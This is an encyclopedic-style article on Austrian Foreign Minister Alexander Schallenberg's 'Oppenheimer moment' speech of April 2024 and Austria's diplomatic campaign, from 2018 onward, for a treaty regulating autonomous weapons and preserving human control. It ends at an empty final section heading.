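# Alexander Schallenberg's "Oppenheimer moment" and Austria's push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

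## Schallenberg, Austria and autonomous weapons before 2024

Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's foreign minister for most of the years from 2019 to 2025, pressed for an international treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024 he called them the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Austrian diplomats had already called for a ban in 2018, before he took office, and in 2021 Schallenberg told parliament that he expected a treaty within a few years.

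### Autonomous weapons and human control

A common working definition of autonomous weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how such a weapon works. A person switches it on, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature. The weapon fires when the readings match a general description of a target, called the "target profile". The person who switched it on need not know exactly which object will trigger it, or when.

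Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence. Landmines qualify, as do the guns on warships that automatically shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. A drone that only navigates by itself does not qualify, and neither does software that suggests targets to an officer. According to the ICRC, except with mines, armed forces today mostly aim autonomous weapons at objects like missiles and radars, keep civilians out of the area, and have an operator watching who can step in.

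When Austrian politicians speak of "killer robots", they usually mean machines that pick out human beings by algorithm, and they tend to place them in the future. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is broader and includes systems already in service, such as those that shoot down missiles. The worry is that the use of autonomous weapons will spread to attacking people.

Human control, which diplomats often call "meaningful human control", is the requirement that people understand, direct and can limit what a weapon attacks, where and for how long. It does not require a person to fire each shot. The political scientist Frank Sauer warned against confusing it with direct control, since designers can build part of it into the weapon, according to a summary of his talk in *AI on the Battlefield* by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The *Rolling text* (2025),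 a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, lists what human control might involve. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system may carry out alone. They should be able to deactivate the system in time, or equip it to disable itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for instance by learning in the field.

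The experts wrote "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in that draft. At UN consultations, Austria (2025) kept the older wording, insisting that nobody may use autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". The draft was provisional, and the group reached consensus on the basic elements only in September 2026 (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

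### The CCW, its consensus rule and the two-tier approach

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework whose rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states join separately. In March 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) listed 128 parties in its *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, of which 111 had joined the protocol against blinding laser weapons. Advocates of a new protocol often cite this one as a precedent, because states agreed on it before such lasers had become ordinary equipment.

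According to a cabinet paper from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, the parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and the formal group has met since 2017. By 2019 the states had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The researcher Anja Dahlmann, quoted in VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, saw little progress towards binding rules after 2019 and little reason to expect any.

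The reason is that the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a single party can block a text. The expert group follows the same rule. Its mandate, as published by UNODA (2025), is to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The experts may therefore draft rules, but the parties have not agreed that these will become a treaty. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, argued in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that consensus allows a small number of states to block everyone else. He probably meant Russia, the United States and Israel, which Connor (2020), in *Austria wants ethical rules for killer robots*, named as pioneers of the technology that rejected a binding ban.

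Still, one argument for the rule is that it keeps the countries that build the weapons in the negotiations. A treaty without them would bind mainly states that had no such weapons. Austria has responded by using the CCW and other forums at the same time. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, the Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt (2026) gave two reasons besides the deadlock for going beyond the CCW: many states, notably in Asia, have never joined the convention, and its experts look almost only at humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law, proliferation and the risk of escalation.

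Most governments came to favour, in substance, a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate all the others. This would keep the missile-defence guns that navies already rely on lawful under conditions, whereas a total ban would outlaw them. Governments that endorse the approach can still disagree about which weapons to prohibit, and in particular about whether a machine may select and kill a soldier. The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and also any that people design or use to apply force against persons. The experts' draft of December 2025 prohibited using systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it did not prohibit targeting people as such. It included restricting the weapons to military objects only among the measures that states "should" take.

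### Schallenberg's career and the Austrian position he inherited

Schallenberg worked as a diplomat for many years before he entered politics. He joined the Austrian foreign service in 1997, headed the legal department of Austria's mission to the European Union in Brussels, and in 2006 became press spokesman to the foreign minister, Ursula Plassnik. He ran the ministry's strategic planning from 2013 and its European department from 2016, both under Sebastian Kurz as foreign minister.

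Schallenberg became foreign minister on 3 June 2019. He left the post on 11 October 2021 to succeed Kurz as chancellor, resigned after eight weeks, and returned to the foreign ministry on 6 December. He remained foreign minister until 3 March 2025, and from 10 January that year he was also acting chancellor.

Austria already supported a ban on autonomous weapons when Schallenberg became foreign minister. In *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle („Killer-Robotern“)*, a parliamentary motion to ban weapons without human control, Ernst-Dziedzic and Kugler (2020) traced this position to April 2018, when Austria spoke out for a prohibition. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW start negotiating a legally binding instrument to preserve human control over the essential functions of weapons. According to the two deputies, Schallenberg took up the call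 for a ban at the UN General Assembly in September 2019, less than four months into the job.

Schallenberg himself added the plan for a conference, or at least announced it. In November 2020 he told the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that states had to make rules before killer robots reached the battlefield. According to Connor, he wanted a meeting in Vienna in 2021 to start a process that would "hopefully lead to an international convention", with those on landmines and cluster munitions as models.

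### The speech to parliament, 24 February 2021

The Austrian parliament debated the motion late on a Wednesday evening. Hans Stefan Hintner (2021), a deputy of Schallenberg's People's Party, complained that the public broadcaster's website had called the agenda item "bizarre" that morning.

Robert Laimer (2021), a Social Democrat, asked for more than the motion offered. He argued that artificial intelligence had decided the outcome of the recent war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and he wanted the United Nations to work for a ban under international law. He also wanted Austria to outlaw the development, production, procurement, sale, import, export, transit and possession of fully autonomous weapons on its own territory.

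Schallenberg spoke for three minutes from 23:21. According to the official record (Schallenberg, 2021), he spent about half of that time on a dispute about press freedom in Austria before turning "only very briefly" to autonomous weapons. He replied to Laimer's call for a national law that Austria wanted to go much further and have a worldwide ban under international law. He said that an algorithm of zeros and ones must not decide over life and death, and that ethically and morally a human being had to make that decision.

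Schallenberg then said that Austria would hold an international conference in Vienna that autumn and build a broad front of experts, non-governmental organisations and states, modelled on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. He had already discussed the plan in Geneva with a number of organisations, which he described as delighted to see Austria in the lead. He believed that "in some years" there would be an international treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that can make decisions about death based purely on an algorithm. Even in this, his most sweeping statement, he limited the ban to weapons that act without a human decision, which leaves room for the two-tier approach that Austria later set out in detail.

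It was less convincing as a reply to Laimer. A worldwide ban would cover more countries, but it depended on the consent of other governments, several of which had already refused, while a national law needed only a majority in parliament. Laimer had asked for both, so he did not have to choose between them.

Minutes later the deputies adopted the motion unanimously, according to the Austrian Parliament's record of the vote, *Abstimmung über die Tagesordnungspunkte 37 und 38* (2021). In the resolution, the Austrian Parliament's *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle („Killer-Robotern“)* (2021), they asked the government to work for an international ban in the CCW and in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and to help keep such weapons ineligible for money from the European Defence Fund. The resolution did not mention a law for Austria.

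No such law followed, at least up to June 2026. In March 2025 the Green deputy David Stögmüller (2025), in *Nationales Verbot von Vollautonomen Waffensystemen („Killer-Robotern“)*, called on the government to quickly draft one covering development, possession and acquisition. On 11 June 2026 Stögmüller and Disoski (2026), in *Einsatz gegen Vollautonome Waffensysteme*, repeated the demand and argued that a national ban would make Austria an international pioneer. They would not have demanded a ban that was already in force. Both motions covered a narrower set of weapons than Laimer's list, namely systems that operate unpredictably and select and attack human beings on their own.

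### The online conference of September 2021

The conference, "Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems", took place by video call over two afternoons, on 15 and 16 September 2021. Its stated purpose was modest compared with the February speech. The event's website, the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs' *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), says the organisers wanted to help the expert group in Geneva reach a successful outcome before the CCW's review conference that December. Schallenberg was now supporting the CCW's consensus process while citing as his models the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, which had ended in treaties outside the CCW.

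He opened the event beside Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, Phil Twyford, New Zealand's disarmament minister, and Gilles Carbonnier, vice president of the ICRC. Twelve experts then spoke on three panels about law, ethics and international security. The speakers' list in the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs' *Programme* (2021) includes nobody from the Russian, American or Israeli governments, so the strong agreement that observers noted was among people who mostly wanted new rules already.

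*Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021), published on the website of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives the fullest account. They report that Schallenberg's starting point was that technology was developing faster than governance. He did not want to be technophobic, because technology could also serve human rights, and he thought policymakers needed the industry in the discussion to understand what they were discussing. He distinguished today's technology companies from traditional arms dealers, but he would not leave human control to the industry's self-regulation, so he wanted a legal norm. He hoped the conference would be a first step in a longer process leading to a treaty.

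The following day Liz O'Sullivan, the head of the company Parity, used her own experience to show why self-regulation might not be enough. She had worked at Clarifai, a start-up that at first avoided military contracts but later joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone strikes. She organised resistance among the staff and left when the company refused to rule out building weapons. This is one person's account of one firm, but it shows how a company's restraint can lapse when its business changes.

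Carbonnier said that targeting humans "amounts to death by algorithm" and asked for it to be prohibited. Sauer argued that weapons reacting to each other at machine speed remove the time to de-escalate, whether or not machines can obey the law. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy gained that time by stalling while his military advisers pressed for air strikes. Sauer granted that humans make mistakes too, but said they don't all make the same mistake at the same moment.

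Someone in the audience asked how to define human control, as delegates in Geneva also had. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, said the states willing to lead should come together and write a treaty that embodies a shared idea of control, rather than settle the definition first and work out the rules afterwards. That is a reasonable way for like-minded states to start, though a sceptical government could fairly object to joining a negotiation whose central term is still undefined.

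The participants also did not settle where to negotiate. Twyford wanted to give the CCW every possible opportunity. Wanda Muñoz, a disarmament consultant from Latin America, wanted like-minded countries to start a process elsewhere if the CCW failed. Article 36's *International law and safeguarding human control* described the event as a further sign of growing political will. Schallenberg became chancellor less than four weeks after the event and returned to the foreign ministry one week before the review conference was due to open.

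In the spring of 2023 the parties still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Social Democrat Petra Bayr had asked Schallenberg in writing what had become of the ban, and on 26 May Schallenberg (2023) answered that Austria was still working for a stronger mandate so that negotiations could begin. He cited a paper on ethics with a group of seven states in 2021, another with a group of 23 in 2022, and an Austrian paper in March 2023 with concrete elements for a two-tier instrument. He now described the aim as "international legal regulation" that included a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. He added that the European Defence Fund was not his ministry's responsibility. In April 2024, the month of the Vienna speech, a deputy in the Austrian Parliament recalled the unanimous vote of 2021 and complained that there had been very little movement since.

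## The "Oppenheimer moment" speech and the case for a binding treaty

Austria held a second, much larger conference on autonomous weapons at Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. Schallenberg opened it with the speech that made the Oppenheimer comparison famous.

### The speech of 29 April 2024

Schallenberg spoke of a "ring of fire" stretching from Russia's war on Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel, according to Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. He said that autonomous weapons would "soon fill the world's battlefields", that AI-enabled drones and AI-based target selection were already signs of this, and that technology was racing ahead of politics. In an extract quoted in Weiss's *At the Crossroads*, he then asked how to avoid ceding life-and-death decisions to machines, how to deal with algorithms prone to mistakes and bias,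 and how to stop an arms race and keep the technology from terrorists.

Schallenberg then said, "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation." Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* records that he added "we cannot let this moment pass without taking action" and called for international rules and norms to ensure human control. He appealed to people inside and outside governments to raise their voices because they had only "a small window of opportunity", in the wording of The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*. According to Klare, he warned that the "preventative window" was closing.

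According to Voice of Nigeria's *Austria Urges Global Action on AI Weapons*, Schallenberg acknowledged that any loss of life in war is one too many, but asked that humans "at least" keep the decision over who lives and who dies. This central demand was modest, since he did not promise that human control would make wars less deadly.

A longer "Oppenheimer moment" sentence also circulates, but it comes from the Chair's Summary, the closing document that Austria issued the day after the speech, and not from the speech itself. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) quotes the sentence, in which geopolitical tensions threaten to "lead a major scientific breakthrough down a very ...". Later that year, Austrian diplomats wrote more cautiously in their country's submission to the UN Secretary-General that this "could be" the Oppenheimer moment. The Austrian ambassador Aloisia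 Wörgetter used the phrase again in May 2025, after Schallenberg had left office, according to Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

In 2021 Schallenberg predicted a treaty prohibiting weapons that kill on the decision of an algorithm. "Rules and norms" is a looser phrase, which could even cover a declaration without legal force. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reports that he still wanted a complete ban on weapons that operate without human input, but both he and the Austrian parliament had begun to emphasize regulation. Parliament had asked for a ban in 2021. On 17 April 2024, twelve days before the speech, it adopted an all-party motion for a binding instrument to "regulate" autonomous weapons. The two-tier approach probably explains the change, because a ban is only half of it.

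### Oppenheimer after 1945, and where the comparison fails

The precedent is discouraging. In early 1946 Oppenheimer was the leading scientist on the panel that drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the American government. The report proposed that an international authority control uranium mining and the plants that make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

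The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970.

The comparison works as a warning. Governments had a short time to agree on controls for nuclear weapons, and they failed because neither side would give up an advantage before it trusted the other. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described a similar obstacle in Vienna when she said the major military powers did not trust each other in the talks.

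People at the conference disagreed about which moment the phrase meant. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who had organised the event, told Weiss that it referred to the period after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when Oppenheimer, Einstein and others warned of nuclear weapons and pushed for regulation. AI experts were now giving similar warnings. The political scientist Frank Sauer took it to mean the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, and said that this stage was over. "I would rather call it a Hiroshima moment," he said, according to Ermert's *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*. Kmentt's reading also implies that the first use has already happened and that governments can still prevent only what comes after it.

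Given the many plans for international regulation, a Dutch representative preferred the term "Grotius moment", after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist who helped found modern international law. This label is more hopeful because it refers to lawmaking rather than regret over an invention.

The comparison fails mainly because the weapons differ. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can produce, so inspectors have something to look for. Autonomy is largely software, and anyone who has it can copy it. Acheson and Pytlak reported that Nakamitsu called the Cold War arms race an unhelpful model at the 2021 conference, because few countries possess nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop the technologies behind AI and many others can obtain them. In Vienna, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco,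 said that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming knowledge could now make drones capable of causing widespread casualties. Kmentt himself told Asian diplomats in April 2026 that "these are not WMD" (weapons of mass destruction) and that they would be relatively cheap and spread easily.

Kmentt had already concluded from this during the conference that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work," as he told Tirone (2024) in an interview for *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*. His reason was that the subject was a combination of dual-use technologies, not a single weapon. Tirone understood him to mean that countries might have to make do for now with export controls and existing humanitarian law. This is much more cautious than the minister's speech, but it is compatible with wanting a treaty, provided that the treaty regulates how armies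 use the weapons instead of limiting how many they own.

The fear is also different. Jaura (2026) observes in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* that people in the nuclear age mostly feared a human would push the button, while the danger now is that the decision to attack slowly moves from a human to a machine. No single autonomous drone can destroy a city. Yet in a Scientific American opinion piece, *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter who had attended the conference stretches the analogy to another "Destroyer of Worlds" and humanity on the brink. The case for rules does not depend on that claim, and a reader who doubts it may wrongly dismiss the rest.

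### Battlefield use and the closing window

Schallenberg's claim that prevention was still possible depends on what armies were already doing, and in 2024 the evidence was mixed. Diplomats said that drones in Ukraine were designed to find their way to the target when jamming cut them off from their operators. Such a drone is not usually considered an autonomous weapon if its pilot has already picked the target. But participants in Vienna also discussed software upgrades that give a jammed drone the final decision on what to destroy, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Sauer had this kind of drone in mind when he spoke of Hiroshima.

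Other examples fit less well. *+972 Magazine* had reported that Israel used a program called Lavender to generate assassination targets in Gaza, but Israel disputed the report. Even if the report was right, software that proposes names to officers does not itself attack anyone. AFP wrote at the time that most autonomous weapons were still ideas or prototypes. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the conference that reports of their use in current wars were hard to verify definitively, though she found the trends disturbing (ICRC, 2024).

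By April 2026, two years later, Kmentt was calling autonomous weapons a reality and "no science-fiction". He said the biggest threat was a "race to the bottom" in which states undermine existing law. It was clearly already too late to prevent the first use of such weapons, and some, such as landmines and missile-defence guns, had been in use long before Schallenberg spoke. Governments could still try to stop machines from routinely selecting people as targets, but jamming makes this harder because it gives an advantage to armies whose drones need no pilot.

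A late treaty can still be worth having. Armies had laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997. That ban is now a better precedent for autonomous weapons than the blinding-laser protocol, which fits Schallenberg's "preventative window" more closely because it came before the weapon was in ordinary use.

### The ethical argument

The demand that humans decide who lives and who dies does not depend on how well the machines work. The human rights lawyer Heyns (2017) separated two questions. The first is whether a machine can target lawfully, which means telling civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm. The second is whether a machine should have power over a person's life even if it can target lawfully, since this may violate the right to dignity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, answered the second question in an earlier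 message to the expert group, published by the United Nations, in which he called machines with the discretion to take lives "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant".

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes two arguments that critics base on machines not being human. One is that a decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. The other is that a machine without compassion or human understanding can never comply with the law. The claim about sacrifice looks weak, because a crew that fires a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away risks very little, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the attack unlawful.

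The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) argues that self-targeting weapons could be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, much as self-driving cars could reduce road deaths. In Vienna, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn gave examples of AI errors, including a system that mistook a referee's bald head for the football. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons that can target humans, according to The Decoder.

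Better accuracy could settle Heyns's first question but not the second. The second is hard to limit to autonomous weapons, because an artillery officer who shells a position does not consider each person in it either. Austria's proposal reflects some of this difficulty. In its UN submission, Austria asks for a ban on weapons that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". Spoljaric asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, without that qualification. A government could sign Austria's version and still maintain that a machine may select an enemy soldier as a target.

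### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of a treaty accept that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, a point that opposing governments can use to argue against one. Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, said in Vienna that the law was not an "empty room", but that states needed a binding instrument to clarify how it applies to AI-powered weapons. Austria similarly holds that the law applies fully but that states have not developed it far enough.

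At the 2021 conference, the lawyer Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, of an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, said that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control, although several of its rules imply it. States therefore still had to work out what control means in practice. Another lawyer, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, said that the law already prohibits unpredictable weapons, because nobody can guarantee that their use will stay within legal limits. His point also supports sceptics of a treaty, since a ban on weapons that are already unlawful would mostly repeat existing law. The treaty's value would then lie in clarity, which Gisel said the rules on blinding lasers had provided.

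The second tier would create the new obligations. According to Austria's submission, the people who use an autonomous weapon need to have a functional understanding of it and to adequately assess the place where they use it. They use both to work out limits much like those in the Geneva experts' draft. Richard Moyes of Article 36 said in Vienna that an attacker must be able to judge what the system can do in a particular situation, though nobody has to understand every algorithm.

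Existing law looks weakest on responsibility. Heyns noted that it is unclear whom to hold responsible when robots make mistakes. Moyes told Weiss that all legal frameworks on the use of force assume that people make the decisions and can answer for them. Austria would require those who authorise an attack to be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. If they could not, they would be at fault for the authorisation itself and could not shift the blame to the software. Austria also wants the treaty to draw on human rights law and international criminal law, because it thinks people are very likely to use these weapons outside armed conflict too.

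### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States preferred voluntary commitments. In November 2023 its State Department released a "Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", which governments can endorse without taking on legal obligations. As Klare (2024) describes the text in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, autonomous weapons have legitimate uses on the battlefield if armies follow international law and keep them "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Britain and several other American allies favoured this approach. Washington also convened a conference on the subject in March 2024, a month before the Vienna conference, according to Klare.

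Campaigners were scathing about voluntary measures. Steve Goose, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024), said that they "only pave the way for a future of automated killing". Nakamitsu and the ICRC's chief legal officer also considered them insufficient. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from AI, thought they were often well-intentioned but unlikely to slow the spread of the weapons.

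Austrian diplomats were friendlier to the American process, calling it complementary and valuable in 2024. At UN consultations in May 2025, Austria supported it as one of several efforts that create momentum for regulation. This was sensible because a treaty within the CCW would need American consent.

According to the Scientific American piece, China, Russia, Iran and India had not endorsed the declaration in 2024. That is a serious gap, but they would probably stay out of a treaty too, and the United States might also stay out. The better argument for a treaty is that a government can drop a political commitment whenever its policy changes, while leaving a treaty requires formal notice and usually takes some months. States may end up with both a treaty and political commitments. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, described the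 task for the end of 2026 as balancing binding rules, political commitments and new governance frameworks.

### Rivals, definitions and verification

Much of the resistance comes from the fear that restraint would give rivals an advantage. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* argues that a view of security that puts military superiority first helps explain why China, Russia and the United States have united against a ban. Moyes said that highly militarised states do not want any constraint on their options.

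Aguirre, who supports a treaty, answered in Vienna that it would not stop countries from developing defences against autonomous weapons. Spoljaric, another supporter, pointed out that treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them.

Neither answer will fully satisfy a country that expects an invasion. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that chooses its own target still works and a piloted one may not. The landmine convention, one of Schallenberg's models, has come under such pressure. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Under the two-tier approach, armies could go on using autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, which reduces the military disadvantage of restraint but does not eliminate it.

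The British government has refused to adopt even a working definition of autonomous weapons, saying one would be "a gift to our adversaries". Aguirre called this an excuse and said that the treaty on biological weapons has no precise definitions either. The comparison is limited because that treaty bans a whole class of weapons, whereas a two-tier treaty has to separate lawful autonomous weapons from unlawful ones, so its wording matters more.

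Austria uses the common definition but leaves out the word "lethal", since humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death. Sauer advised against listing banned weapons, because a list could wrongly brand air-defence systems like the Patriot as killer robots. He wanted to look instead at what a system does at each step from finding a target to attacking it. The term "fully autonomous" causes more confusion. Guterres once said that he knew of no state in favour of fully autonomous weapons empowered to take human life, yet American diplomats told a CCW meeting before the Vienna conference that the United States already had fully autonomous systems. Guterres and the diplomats probably meant different things by the term.

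The nuclear comparison most clearly exposes the problem of verification. Two drones of the same model may differ only in their software, and their owner can change it after an inspector has left. Austria proposes that states keep reviewing these systems, including their training data, during research, development, purchase and use. They would do so within an international framework for regularly examining how states carry out the rules. Governments would presumably still hold most of the evidence. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. Rules on use are somewhat easier to check than rules on possession, because investigators can examine wreckage, recordings and orders, but only after an attack.

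## The Vienna conference of April 2024 and the Chair's Summary

Schallenberg's speech opened two days of debate, with no treaty text under negotiation. The Austrian foreign ministry had named the conference "Humanity at the Crossroads". According to VCDNP, Kmentt told a webinar two weeks before it opened that the conference would produce a summary by the chair, not a negotiated outcome document. Austria would send the summary to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views for a report to the General Assembly.

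### Why Austria met outside the CCW

At the webinar, Kmentt cited the Geneva expert group's narrow mandate and the need to involve more states, two points he repeated in 2026. He also wanted civil society to take part. By holding its own conference, Austria could choose the topics and prevent any government from vetoing the result, though the result would not be binding.

People disagreed about what this meant for the Geneva talks. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises a commentary by the researcher Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, who argued that Austria was trying to push states to break with the existing discussions. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, preferred to see the conference as help and hoped such initiatives would "further boost and stimulate" the group's efforts, according to the Government of the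 Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*. Austria's later conduct fits in den Bosch's view better. Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called a successful end to the group's work "the immediate priority" and wanted the group to recommend treaty negotiations. Still, outside pressure works best if the group has some reason to fear losing the subject to another forum.

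Austria counted over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, and called the conference the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Computer Weekly reported more than 900 people from 140 countries. By either count, more states attended than belonged to the CCW, which had 126 parties at the time, according to Ethik und Militär.

Many of them had already met at regional conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Austria chose diplomats from three of these host countries, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, to each moderate a panel with an Austrian colleague. Campaigners had their own forum the day before. Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the peace organisation PAX organised it in partnership with the Austrian government, as Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes. Austria was therefore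 hardly a neutral host, and it was open about this.

### The panels and main speakers

Four expert panels followed the ministers. The first discussed how the technology would change conflict, and its speakers included the defence analyst Franz-Stefan Gady and Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International. The second discussed how far the law requires humans to make decisions about force. The third dealt with ethics, including what it means for sensors and algorithms to treat people as data. The fourth discussed how societies live with automated decisions and what they had learned from civilian uses of AI.

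No American or Russian official was on the programme in 2021. In 2024 both countries made statements, as did China, Britain and France, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But none of the five had an official on a panel. The ministers on panels came from countries such as Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Albania and Sierra Leone.

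Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, built her legal case on proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with its military advantage. Somebody has to make that comparison before attacking, and she asked how a user could do so without knowing exactly what the weapon would strike, or where or when. This argument is strong against a weapon that searches a city for hours but weak against a gun that watches open sea for missiles. Spoljaric accordingly wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and only restrict most others. She also wanted to ban weapons that target humans, partly on the ethical ground that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software was dehumanising. To those who thought existing law sufficient, she replied that states had adopted seven new humanitarian law treaties in three decades.

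Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, gave the keynote. He also focused on the targeting of people, and according to Article 36, the Chair's Summary took up this point. Richard Moyes, Article 36's director, argued that states should ban any weapon that cannot be used under meaningful human control. At a side event, he added that national reviews of new weapons would be a key tool under a treaty but could not replace one.

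### What the Chair's Summary contains

Kmentt read out the Chair's Summary at the end of the second day. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reprints it in full. The summary is, in its own words, "exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary" and "without prejudice to the positions of States". Delegations did not negotiate the wording or vote on it, so governments did not agree to anything by attending or speaking. The summary also contains the warning about a closing "preventive window" that Klare attributed to Schallenberg.

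The summary states that human control "must prevail in the use of force". Like Austria's UN submission, it holds that people remain accountable and must understand both the weapon and the conditions of its use. It concludes that a system nobody can adequately understand or limit to a specific context cannot be under human control or be used lawfully.

The summary is softer on targeting people than Spoljaric and Tallinn, who had asked for a ban. It calls such targeting "a most pressing ethical issue" and adds the practical objection that weapons that tell groups of people apart may inherit bias from their data and make grievous mistakes, especially about people who are already marginalised.

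The summary also describes risks to international security. The weapons' speed may leave no time for human control, and machines reacting to other machines could escalate a conflict. Distance from the fighting might also lower the political threshold for using force, presumably because a government risks fewer of its own soldiers. The summary warns of an arms race, of armed groups obtaining the weapons, and of risks in policing as well as war. It also invokes the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Austria takes the clause as evidence that the law can develop along with public concern.

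The summary's central rule is the two-tier approach. It describes "strong convergence" on the view that states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable", and appropriately regulate the rest. The convergence on structure was real. The United States told the UN that it had also submitted a two-tier proposal in Geneva, together with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. But the prohibitions it quoted cover weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which no commander would be responsible. The United States holds that existing humanitarian law already supplies the prohibitions. The phrase "ethically unacceptable" goes further than existing law, and the summary does not define it.

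The Americans also rejected the emphasis on control. In their example, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively approves each strike it recommends, and so exercises hardly any judgement. This is a good objection to a treaty that only requires a person to press the button, but a weaker one to the summary, which asks for "informed, moral engagement" by those who decide.

The document closes by affirming "our strong commitment" to work urgently for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". It does not specify where states should negotiate. It repeats the call by Spoljaric and the Secretary-General to finish negotiations by 2026 but sets no deadline of its own.

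### Which states endorsed it

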